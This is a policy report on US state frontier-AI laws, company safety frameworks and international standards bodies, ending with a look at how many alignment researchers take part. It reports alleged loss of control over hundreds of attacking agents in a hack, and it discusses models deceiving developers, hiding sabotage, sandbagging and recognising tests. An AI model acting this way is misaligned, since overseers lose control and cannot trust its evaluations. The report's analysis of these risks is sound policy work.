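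In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators allowed a much narrower substitute. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if it is roughly as strict, but signing the EU code doesn't count.

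### Breaking a framework and rewriting it

Suppose the company in the virus example has promised to block dangerous questions once 40% of novices can produce a workable plan with its model's help. If the figure reaches 44% and the company releases the model without the block, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. But if the company first raises its threshold to 50%, the same release would probably comply.

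The company would have to publish the new threshold with a justification, but it wouldn't need any official to accept the justification. The 30-day deadline could fall after the release, so the public might read a summary of the model's risk assessment before seeing the threshold behind it. Neither law specifies which version of the framework binds the company in the meantime.

A framework can also contain exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that used such a clause could argue that it was following its framework.

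The laws may even reward vague promises. A company breaks the law if it promises outside testing of every new model and skips it once, but probably doesn't if it promises only to "consider" outside testing and never arranges any. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise changing "will" to "may", which has much the same effect as changing "shall" to "should" in a standard. The EU's code limits this somewhat by requiring measurable tiers.

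The fines are also small. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the lowest that the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. The bigger deterrent is probably the publicity of a lawsuit, together with the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

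A first dispute came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and so the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. A court would make the final decision in such a case, but the company has an advantage in arguing about what its own text means.

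Outsiders may never learn about less visible breaches. To help expose them, SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

### What California took out, and what New York can add

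Earlier versions of SB 53 gave outsiders a larger role. A bill analysis by the California Assembly lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internally used models confidential.

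Some amendments made the bill more demanding. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added a requirement for capability thresholds, drawing on an expert working group's recommendations. At that point, the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

As a result, no California agency has the power to write the technical detail that the law leaves out. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review annually whether definitions such as "frontier model" need updating, considering widely accepted standards. But it can only make recommendations to the Legislature.

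New York has left itself more room to make rules. Its Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers, will get a new office for the RAISE Act, funded by the large developers. The office can adopt rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. It probably couldn't set a threshold for biological risk, but it might be able to make companies explain in more detail how they set their own. Financial supervisors have long experience of examining companies' internal risk controls, but they would need to hire AI specialists.

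### Federal opposition

New York's legislature passed its law in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law much closer to California's SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states.

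On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or Congress to override it. By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden either Act, and the three detailed bills then before it would leave stronger state laws in place. Under its own terms, SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it.

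### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. SB 53 isn't the main basis of the case, but it could still play a part because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes.

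The complaint accuses OpenAI of something close to what SB 53 punishes. It alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. But a company's internal policies can go well beyond the framework it publishes, and SB 53 makes only the framework binding.

The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged violations. The fines are less important: Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. Even if the court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as a violation, each defendant would owe only $1.75 million.

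SB 53's reporting duty may not have covered the hack either. It applies to critical safety incidents, which generally require death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale described above. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of the others may not count as critical safety incidents under SB 53.

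OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that California's suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

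METR had published its own assessment five days earlier, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

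The case shows why people might want companies to write these rules. Few outsiders would know how to define a dangerous rate of AI progress. Counting expected progress was also a good idea, because a company that waits for proof of a speed-up may have little time left to respond. Anthropic also gave access to an evaluator that later criticised it publicly.

But Anthropic also decided where the threshold was, measured its own progress towards it and judged when it had crossed it. METR could check the August report only because Anthropic chose to open its records. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers can't judge for themselves how far off the August report was.

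SB 53 would be hard to use here. An expectation is a matter of judgement, so to prove that Anthropic should have declared the threshold met in August, the state would need to know what its managers expected at the time. The law's ban on misleading statements also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and METR's criticism isn't an accusation of bad faith. The securities filing probably gave Anthropic a stronger legal reason to be candid, because investors can bring large claims against companies that mislead them.

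### Company frameworks and formal standards

Ziosi and colleagues' comparison suggests that frameworks and formal standards have nearly opposite weaknesses. Standards such as ISO 31000, on general risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI, describe a thorough process but don't specify which dangers from advanced models to look for. ISO normally reviews its standards only every five years, while a company can revise its framework as soon as it learns something new. Frameworks also already include several practices that general risk standards rarely do, such as outside testing of models and staged releases.

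The standards are better at making an organisation explain how it assesses risk. They call for it to define what it means by risk, justify its criteria and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. The memo by Ziosi and colleagues found that the five companies' frameworks often left these implicit. It was also unclear whether a company's thresholds for different dangers represented similar levels of risk, or how the company combined the results of several tests into one judgement.

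Aviation regulators use a more complete threshold. They accept catastrophic failures only if these occur less than once in a billion flight hours, so an engineer can explain how much safety the limit provides. The 40% threshold in the virus example does not indicate how much safety it provides. The company would struggle to estimate this because nobody has decades of data on AI-assisted attacks, but it could at least publish its assumptions about who would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

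Legislators could require companies to explain why they chose their thresholds and still let them set their own. At present, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a justification only for changes. A company that raised its threshold from 40% to 50% would have to publish its reasons, but it would not have had to justify the original 40%.

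## Do other bodies write rules for frontier models?

SB 53 requires AI companies to describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. The main committee for international AI standards is SC 42, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. It wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. SC 42 is now working on a standard for testing language models, but the proposal mentions misuse only in passing and doesn't mention misalignment.

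### One country, one vote

Countries join SC 42 through their national standards bodies, as they do in JTC 21. The committee had 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts in September 2025, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025). It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more. ANSI, the American body, provides the secretariat, and the chair is also American. Two of the five main working groups have Irish convenors, and the others have convenors from the United States, Japan and China.

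CEN and CENELEC give large countries more votes, but in ISO and IEC each country has one, and abstentions don't count. An international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. A *technical specification*, which ISO uses when experts haven't yet reached full agreement, only has to pass the two-thirds test. If the 49 participating members all voted and nobody else did, 13 countries could block a standard, but it would take 17 to block a specification.

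The committee's resolutions record objections by country. At the October 2024 plenary in Versailles, for example, Germany and the United Kingdom objected to a resolution on a proposed project, while Australia and Brazil abstained (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). The resolutions do not show which experts persuaded the objecting countries or who employs those experts.

The committee held its April 2026 plenary in Singapore. On the opening day, the hosts expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts to attend, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). That would be about half of the committee's member countries and a third of its experts.

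### ISO/IEC 42119-8

Singapore used the meeting to promote ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard it had proposed for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red teaming, people or other models improvise prompts to find a system's weaknesses.

BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, which contains the text of the proposal, says the document will define benchmarking and red-teaming methods, set requirements for using them, and cover how to analyse and document the results. For example, a bank testing its customer chatbot might run a benchmark that measures how often the chatbot invents an interest rate, then red-team it by trying to talk it into revealing another customer's balance.

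The proposal expressly leaves out figures such as a minimum number of prompts, so the bank would still decide how long its testers keep trying. It also covers only systems with text input and output, and only attacks made through prompts, which excludes data poisoning, for example, where an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, calls for testers to match what a likely attacker could do.

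BSI says the standard is needed because of the risks of invented facts, toxic text, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It adds that red teaming can reveal a "potential for misuse", which a tester could take to include help with a biological weapon. But the proposal doesn't require anyone to test for that, and it doesn't mention deception or loss of control. If the final text keeps to this scope, a company could probably follow all of it without running either the virus test or the office test described earlier.

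The document is also some way from publication. In June 2026, ISO listed it as an approved project with a working group draft. It will be a technical specification, so it needs only the easier vote.

Some of the people working on it come from MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks. MLCommons encourages its members to get involved because "standards are made by those in the room". It says that the related documents 42119-2 and 42119-3 cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. Companies don't have to use the cited benchmarks, but one that needs a test to fit the standard will probably look there first.

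International standards are voluntary, but governments can give them legal force. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on them, with broad exceptions. ISO/IEC (2025) put the final draft of 42119-2 to an eight-week vote and reminded voters on its cover that national regulations may one day refer to such documents.

### Other projects on safety

Several other SC 42 projects have some connection with the safety of AI models:

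- **Red teaming of any AI system (42119-7).** ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards body, describes guidance on identifying risks and planning attacks. The scope isn't limited to prompts, so this document might cover attacks that 42119-8 leaves out.
- **Risks in generative AI (TS 25568).** SC 42 put this forward itself in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), and it has since become an approved project.
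- **Evaluation of large language models (26200).** According to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26200*, the proposed standard would not cover proprietary models, which would exclude OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Voting on the proposal closed in December 2025.
- **Functional safety (TS 22440).** This asks whether equipment that relies on AI stays safe when something fails. It matters for a factory robot, but has little to do with a model that deceives its developers.

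SC 42 may have others among its 61 active projects, and a few people from AI safety groups edit AI standards. But the committee's long-term plans are slow for such a fast-changing field. In the 2025 business plan, one working group put a document on testing systems that keep learning after release at least five years away. Another gave the same timescale for a "potential AGI related topic", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

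### Fifty interviews about the frontier

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) examines whether bodies like ISO should write standards for advanced AI at all. The two Oxford researchers interviewed 50 experts, chosen for their different interests. Some wrote standards for the traditional bodies, some worked for rival groups such as business consortia, and others used standards in government or industry. One interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO", so it was sensible to include people from outside the traditional bodies.

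The interviewees thought standards bodies had good reputations and sound procedures but described serious problems with participation. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Large companies can also place experts on several national committees, so giving each country one vote limits their influence less than it appears to. Countries in the Global South send smaller delegations and often abstain.

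However, interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from SC 42. These companies have no tradition of writing formal standards and can sell their models without them, because a chatbot works whether or not its rivals use the same safety test. Their absence probably reduces their influence on the committee, and it deprives the committee of people whose job is to test the most capable models.

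ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. ISO has faster procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi think these are still too slow for AI and make it easier for companies to capture the process, because fewer people scrutinise the text. Wider participation can slow the work, since new members sometimes reopen questions the group had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi advise formal standards bodies to concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, for which good practice is well established, and to write mainly about processes and management. More agile organisations, such as business consortia and government AI safety institutes, would handle "leading-edge" work like detailed test methods. They oppose giving all the work to these newer bodies. That approach worked for the internet because companies needed common standards for their products to connect, but AI companies have weaker reasons to agree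 on strict safety standards without outside pressure.

The study examined fairness in language models, so its findings apply only partly to dangerous capabilities. Countries disagree about what is fair. One interviewee said that a rule of thumb from American discrimination law would be illegal in Britain. Governments disagree much less about whether a model should help someone make a virus, so consensus on that should be easier to reach. The problem of speed is probably worse for dangerous capabilities, because the methods for testing them are newer than those for testing bias.

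### The case for starting now

BSI makes the opposite argument in the proposal for 42119-8. It describes current testing methods as fragmented and says that industry, including model developers, increasingly wants common ones. Without them, a regulator can't easily compare two companies' results. Also, if a committee starts only when practice has settled and then takes three years, its standard may describe models that nobody sells any more.

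Formal committees also give outsiders rights, such as commenting on drafts. Outsiders don't have these rights in the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies. Leaving test methods to consortia could therefore let companies set the methods for tests they have to pass.

Some people, including those working on the INCITS project, have decided not to wait. Marta Ziosi, who worked on the interview study, made recommendations with colleagues for future frontier standards in October 2025, four months after that study. The two positions are partly compatible, because a standard on how to run a safety framework would mostly describe a process.

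Roberts and Ziosi are probably right about the content of tests, since a list of hacking tasks could be out of date within months. But rules on how much access testers get, how independent they must be and what they must report go out of date much more slowly, even for the newest models. The EU's code already has rules on all three, and a formal committee could start from those without predicting which tests will still be useful in three years.

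### Government institutes as writers of test methods

More than half a dozen governments have set up institutes to study and test advanced AI. Roberts and Ziosi describe the institutes' teams as highly competent technically. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies. It tests whether models can help with biological and cyber attacks, and studies whether they can copy themselves or deliberately do badly on a test. It probably has more people who could write a good deception test than SC 42 does.

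The institutes can publish a method as soon as it is ready. Britain's institute released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations, and Japan's published a guide to red teaming in October 2024. Institutes from several countries also run joint tests. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. The subjects were fairly harmless, but the exercise addressed how to get different laboratories to measure the same thing in the same way, a problem that the crushed rock standard had solved for sulphur. Another exercise followed in February 2025.

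Like NIST's guidance, these methods bind no one until they are included in a standard or contract, or a regulator adopts them. The British institute, for example, has no legal power to make a company run a test or to stop a release, and relies on companies for early access to their models. The EU's AI Office is unusual because it both takes part in the joint tests and can fine companies.

The interview study found that the institutes' links with standards bodies seemed weak. The proposal for 42119-8 does cite their joint tests, Inspect and the Japanese guide, and it follows their general approach of combining benchmarks with red teaming. But it leaves out the tests for dangerous capabilities that are the British institute's speciality.

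### China's committees

China has been much more willing to put numbers in its standards. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published basic security requirements for generative AI services. A provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers who check answers by hand must draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A version of these requirements became a national standard in 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators draw on the requirements when they decide whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

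This specifies how much effort is required, which 42119-8 leaves open, but it covers different risks. The 31 risks mostly concern what a chatbot says, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". A model could score 95% and still be good at hiding sabotage from its developers.

TC260 deals with loss of control in a separate document, its AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, in September 2024, discussed the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from humans. A year later, the second version made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance, and neither version sets a pass mark for this risk.

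Companies help write Chinese standards too. In December 2024 the industry ministry announced a separate 41-member AI standards committee, which includes people from companies such as Baidu and universities such as Peking University.

### A British code becomes a European standard

Britain found a faster route for its AI security rules through ETSI, which companies and government departments can join without going through a national body. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles and said it would take the text to ETSI. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in early 2026.

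ETSI turned the code into a specification in three months, which is unusually quick. It started with a nearly finished text, and much of that text applied established security practice to AI, the kind of subject Roberts and Ziosi consider suitable for formal standards. A government with a good draft on deception tests could try the same route, but it would probably meet more disagreement.

The standard covers protecting AI systems from attackers, such as people who poison training data or hide instructions in a web page that a model will read. It doesn't cover whether the model itself would help an attacker or deceive its operators. It requires developers to test their models' security before release, but says only that they "should" use independent testers. The Commission hasn't cited it under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

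### The Paris Call

Governments can also agree on testing without a standards body. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

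The Call adds little to what OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already agreed to in Europe, because they have signed the EU's code of practice, which is stricter about outside testing. Under the Call, a company could skip outside testing of a new model if it thinks the testing isn't appropriate, and still say it had kept its promise.

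## How many alignment researchers take part, and what keeps others away?

Nobody has counted the alignment researchers who help write AI safety rules. JTC 21 doesn't publish its members' employers, SC 42's resolutions name only a few of its 800 experts, and estimates of the whole field's size differ widely. Judging by the public names, only about three alignment researchers have had a role in JTC 21, the EU's code, the American project or SC 42.

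### How large is the field?

The most detailed estimate of how many people work on technical AI safety is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025. It lists 70 organisations in the field and estimates each one's full-time staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published research. The total was about 600, twice the author's figure for 2022. About 500 more people worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

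Only about 90 of the 600 worked at large AI developers: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Some readers thought these numbers were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that every revision had raised the estimate, and suggested that the total might be too low by 50 to 100%. But the list also includes forecasters, security start-ups and a student group at Harvard, so some of the 600 aren't alignment researchers.

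According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's March newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Olson's rough count found about 373 safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, compared with 15 in the forum post six months earlier. Hiring can't explain much of that gap. Olson doesn't define "safety", so the count may include people who moderate content or write policy, while the forum post includes only teams that do safety research full-time.

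The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours gives a still higher figure of "several thousand people", according to *Safety Research & Resources*, an unofficial wiki. The figure includes everyone working on major AI risks, including academics and researchers inside the companies.

MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, paid for a more thorough count in spring 2026. The contractor who gathered the data writes in the post *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) that an accurate count is hard because some people appear on several organisations' staff lists, contractors appear on none, and many groups work on AI safety only part of the time. MATS had not published the results when the post came out.

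If the field kept growing at the forum post's rate of 21% a year, it would have about 750 people by December 2026, or around 1,500 if the post missed half the people in the field.

### Names on the public record

The table counts people whose involvement is public. "Safety specialist" here means anyone who works mainly on risks from advanced AI. The last column lists only alignment researchers.

| Body | Size | Known safety specialists | Alignment researchers among them |
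|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | About 200 experts | James Gealy, Koen Holtman | Holtman |
| Code of practice, safety chapter | Nine chairs and vice-chairs | Most of the nine | Yoshua Bengio and, more loosely, Alexander Zacherl |
| INCITS project 594202x | Not announced | Chris Meserole | None |
| SC 42 | More than 800 experts | James Gealy | None known |

Holtman leads the AI Standards Lab, a small non-profit that writes contributions to JTC 21's standards. He counts as an alignment researcher because he has worked on reward functions, the formulas that define what an AI system aims for. He has defended that research in forum discussions. Meserole, of the Frontier Model Forum, is close to the American project but may not be a member. Rohit Israni, who chairs the project's parent committee, runs the company CertientAI, according to ANSI.

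Three people make up about 0.4% of a field of 750, and two of the three finished their work when the code came out in July 2025. The true number is certainly higher. More than 1,000 experts follow JTC 21's work at national level, according to slides by the committee's chair (Hallensleben, 2025), and few of their names are public. The count also misses companies' safety staff who advise a colleague on a committee, and researchers who sent written comments on the code. For example, METR and the think tank RAND took part in drafting the code, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk by SaferAI's founder (Campos, 2025).

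The evidence is patchy. Resolutions from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 sometimes name a project's editor, as when the committee supported Wanzhong Ma of China for a standard on describing machine learning models, but they don't give the person's background. Biographies are only occasionally available. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* describes the editor for synthetic data, Asif Malik, as a technology leader from the public sector, finance and retail. That experience is relevant to synthetic data, but someone with the same background would probably struggle to judge a deception test.

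Even if the true number were ten times higher, 96% of the field would not be taking part. Many of these researchers would probably take part under different conditions. At least 15 of the 60 places on the Commission's Scientific Panel went to specialists in alignment or evaluations.

### An engineer with two editing jobs

James Gealy is probably the best-placed safety specialist in formal AI standards. He works for SaferAI, a French non-profit that models the risks of advanced AI and also appears among the AI Office's contractors. Z/Yen's podcast page *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) lists his roles. He co-edits JTC 21's risk management standard, prEN 18228, and edits SC 42's ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming. He leads a new preliminary project at SC 42 on the safety of AI models, systems and applications.

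James Gealy spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, where he tested and operated spacecraft. The Challenger disaster influenced his approach to risk. According to the OECD's profile, *James Gealy*, he also trained satellite operators and helped launch supply ships to the International Space Station. So he is a safety engineer who moved into AI, not an alignment researcher.

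Editors have real influence over the wording because they merge other people's contributions, suggest compromises and see every objection. If a researcher worries that a company will define "acceptable risk" after seeing its test results, an editor can help turn that worry into a requirement an auditor can check.

The May 2026 draft of the risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, with separate clauses on how to establish and update them. It also covers staff competence, foreseeable misuse and testing. JTC 21's confidentiality rules make it hard to tell which of these clauses Gealy improved, if any.

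The draft also has features that an editor can't change. It doesn't specify acceptable risk levels, so providers still choose their own. It follows the traditional approach to product safety because the Commission asked for a standard on high-risk AI systems. Testing takes up about three of its roughly 70 pages, and the examples of hazards are in an informative annex.

If Gealy wanted the standard to require a deception test, he would have to persuade Working Group 2, then the national bodies and finally the Commission, which hasn't asked for one. He might find it easier to add "a system that behaves differently when monitored" to the annex, but providers could ignore it. Working groups also sometimes deal with objections by leaving out the disputed material, even if the standard then covers less than the Commission requested, according to the online guide *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman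 and Emborg, 2022, updated July 2025).

His job on ISO/IEC 42119-8 has similar limits, because an editor can't widen the scope that Singapore proposed.

The preliminary project on safety gives Gealy more influence over scope. In ISO, preliminary work comes before the vote on whether to start a formal project, so its leader can help decide the formal project's scope. If he wants an international standard to cover misalignment, the preliminary stage is the time to propose it.

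### Other safety groups in the room

SaferAI had about 14 staff in 2025, by the forum post's estimate. ETUC reported that SaferAI attended JTC 21's November 2025 plenary through national delegations, since it has no seat of its own. Its other work could create conflicts of interest with its work on standards. Campos said in his talk that SaferAI advises governments and companies, rates companies' safety frameworks and co-wrote the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. It would be better to have several such groups, so that the same people don't write the standard, advise the regulator and grade the companies.

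The AI Standards Lab is even smaller, with two full-time staff by the same estimate. Its main product, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues), is a catalogue of risks and countermeasures for general-purpose AI, written for standards committees to use. This is an efficient way to contribute because the researchers whose findings are in the catalogue don't have to attend meetings, though someone still has to argue for each entry in a working group.

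Before it closed in 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, urged "concerned researchers" to get involved in standards bodies and noted that leading AI developers were absent. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees made much the same complaint about developers in 2025.

### What it costs to take part

Standards work takes years, which is often longer than a research job lasts. *AI Risk Management*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, dates the start of prEN 18228 to 9 April 2024. The German enquiry on the draft ended on 11 November 2026, and the committee still has to deal with the comments. *Open positions* (Holtman, 2023) advertised posts of 8 to 12 months for analysts to write text for JTC 21. An analyst who started with the project would have left before the drafting was half finished, and well before the 18 months that newcomers reportedly need to learn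 the process.

Pouget and colleagues describe the experts as volunteers, with only limited funding for academics, small firms and civil society. A company engineer attends as part of her job, but a university researcher has to find the time herself, along with the money for fees and travel. The documents can also be expensive. DIN sells the draft risk management standard from €173.40.

Philanthropists have paid for some of the work. Good Ventures lists a $200,000 grant to the AI Standards Lab, recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. The Lab's 2023 job advertisement offered $25 to $35 an hour, or roughly $50,000 to $70,000 for a full year. At those rates, the grant would pay about three analysts for a year, with little left for travel.

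AI developers pay far more than standards work does. The contractor who mapped the field thinks someone who entered alignment research in 2022 without technical skills could now be earning a "comfortable" six-figure salary. Some people would take a large pay cut to write standards, but probably few of those who could get a job at Anthropic.

Lack of academic credit is another problem, although there are no good data on how many researchers it puts off. The foreword of prEN 18228 credits JTC 21 and names no authors, so a doctoral student who spent two years on its testing clause would have no publication to list. The AI Standards Lab partly avoids this by publishing its catalogue under six people's names, and members of the Scientific Panel at least appear on a public list.

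Confidentiality adds to the problem. Alignment researchers often post unfinished work online and rely on strangers to find the mistakes, but on JTC 21 they couldn't post a draft clause on deception and ask whether a clever model could get round it.

Some researchers and rule-writers may not know about each other. *Musings from a Lawyer turned AI Safety researcher*, a series of forum posts, reports that AI safety rarely comes up among the people who implement AI laws. In companies that use AI, these people are mostly lawyers, privacy officers and compliance staff, and many may take "AI safety" to mean a security test on a chatbot. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the enquiry drafts of JTC 21's first standards, which were mainly about management and documentation.

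Finally, standards work takes time away from research. If ten alignment researchers each gave a day a week, the field would lose the equivalent of two people, or about 0.3% of its capacity, but the loss would fall on a few small teams. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had about 19 staff in 2025. If it sent one of them to JTC 21 full-time, it would lose about 5% of its staff for years, and the committee might later delete a requirement that person had spent time debating.

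### Can developers' employees speak freely?

Some of the people who know most about testing advanced models work for AI developers. If they join a committee, they bring knowledge of methods that their employers haven't published. JTC 21's code of conduct asks experts to "work for the net benefit of the European community", and Pouget and colleagues note that this can mean setting aside their employers' wishes.

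On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company didn't specify what they had shared.

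The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

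The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds it can't describe without revealing more sensitive information, or the researchers may have followed the rules as they understood them. Either way, the case matters for standards because it concerned contact with outsiders during safety work. Suppose an OpenAI engineer on the INCITS project is asked how many attempts her company gives a model in a hacking test. The answer would help the committee write a good requirement, but she may not be sure she is allowed to give it. After October she would probably check with a lawyer first or say nothing. The three researchers said they feared that communications about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

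Some employees of AI developers still criticise their companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported a week before the firings became public that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their companies. Others speak out after they leave. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe how Jacob Coxon announced in September that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. But a general warning doesn't require confidential information, whereas a standards committee needs the technical detail that employers guard most closely.

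### Is alignment research the missing expertise?

Some people think the committees need more alignment researchers because other experts would miss certain gaps. Suppose a standard required a model to score at least 95% on a deception test. An auditor could confirm that the company had run the test, recorded the score and kept the files. An alignment researcher would also ask whether the model had recognised the test, in which case the score might mean very little. Campos, whose background is in risk management, also warned that models' awareness of their situation "could drastically undermine the value of evaluations".

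The AI Act gives alignment researchers a reason to take part. *Musings from a Lawyer turned AI Safety researcher (ShortForm)* points out that the Act's recital 110 lists unintended problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention. A committee can hardly write good requirements on alignment without anyone who studies it.

The opposing view is that these committees mainly lack people who can write rules that others can follow and check. An alignment researcher might propose that "the provider shall ensure that the model is not deceptive". No auditor could verify that, and the Commission would probably refuse to cite it. Someone with auditing experience would ask what evidence a company must keep, a lawyer would ask which legal duty the clause covers, and a safety engineer would ask what happens if the test fails.

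Campos makes a version of this argument, pointing out that aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry deal with very different dangers but have arrived at much the same steps for managing them. In his view, AI companies were already fairly good at evaluations but weaker at looking for risks they hadn't picked in advance and at describing the scenarios behind their thresholds. Other industries have done both for decades. Campos's organisation sells advice on risk management, so he has an interest here, but alignment researchers also have an interest in believing that their own skills are the scarce ones.

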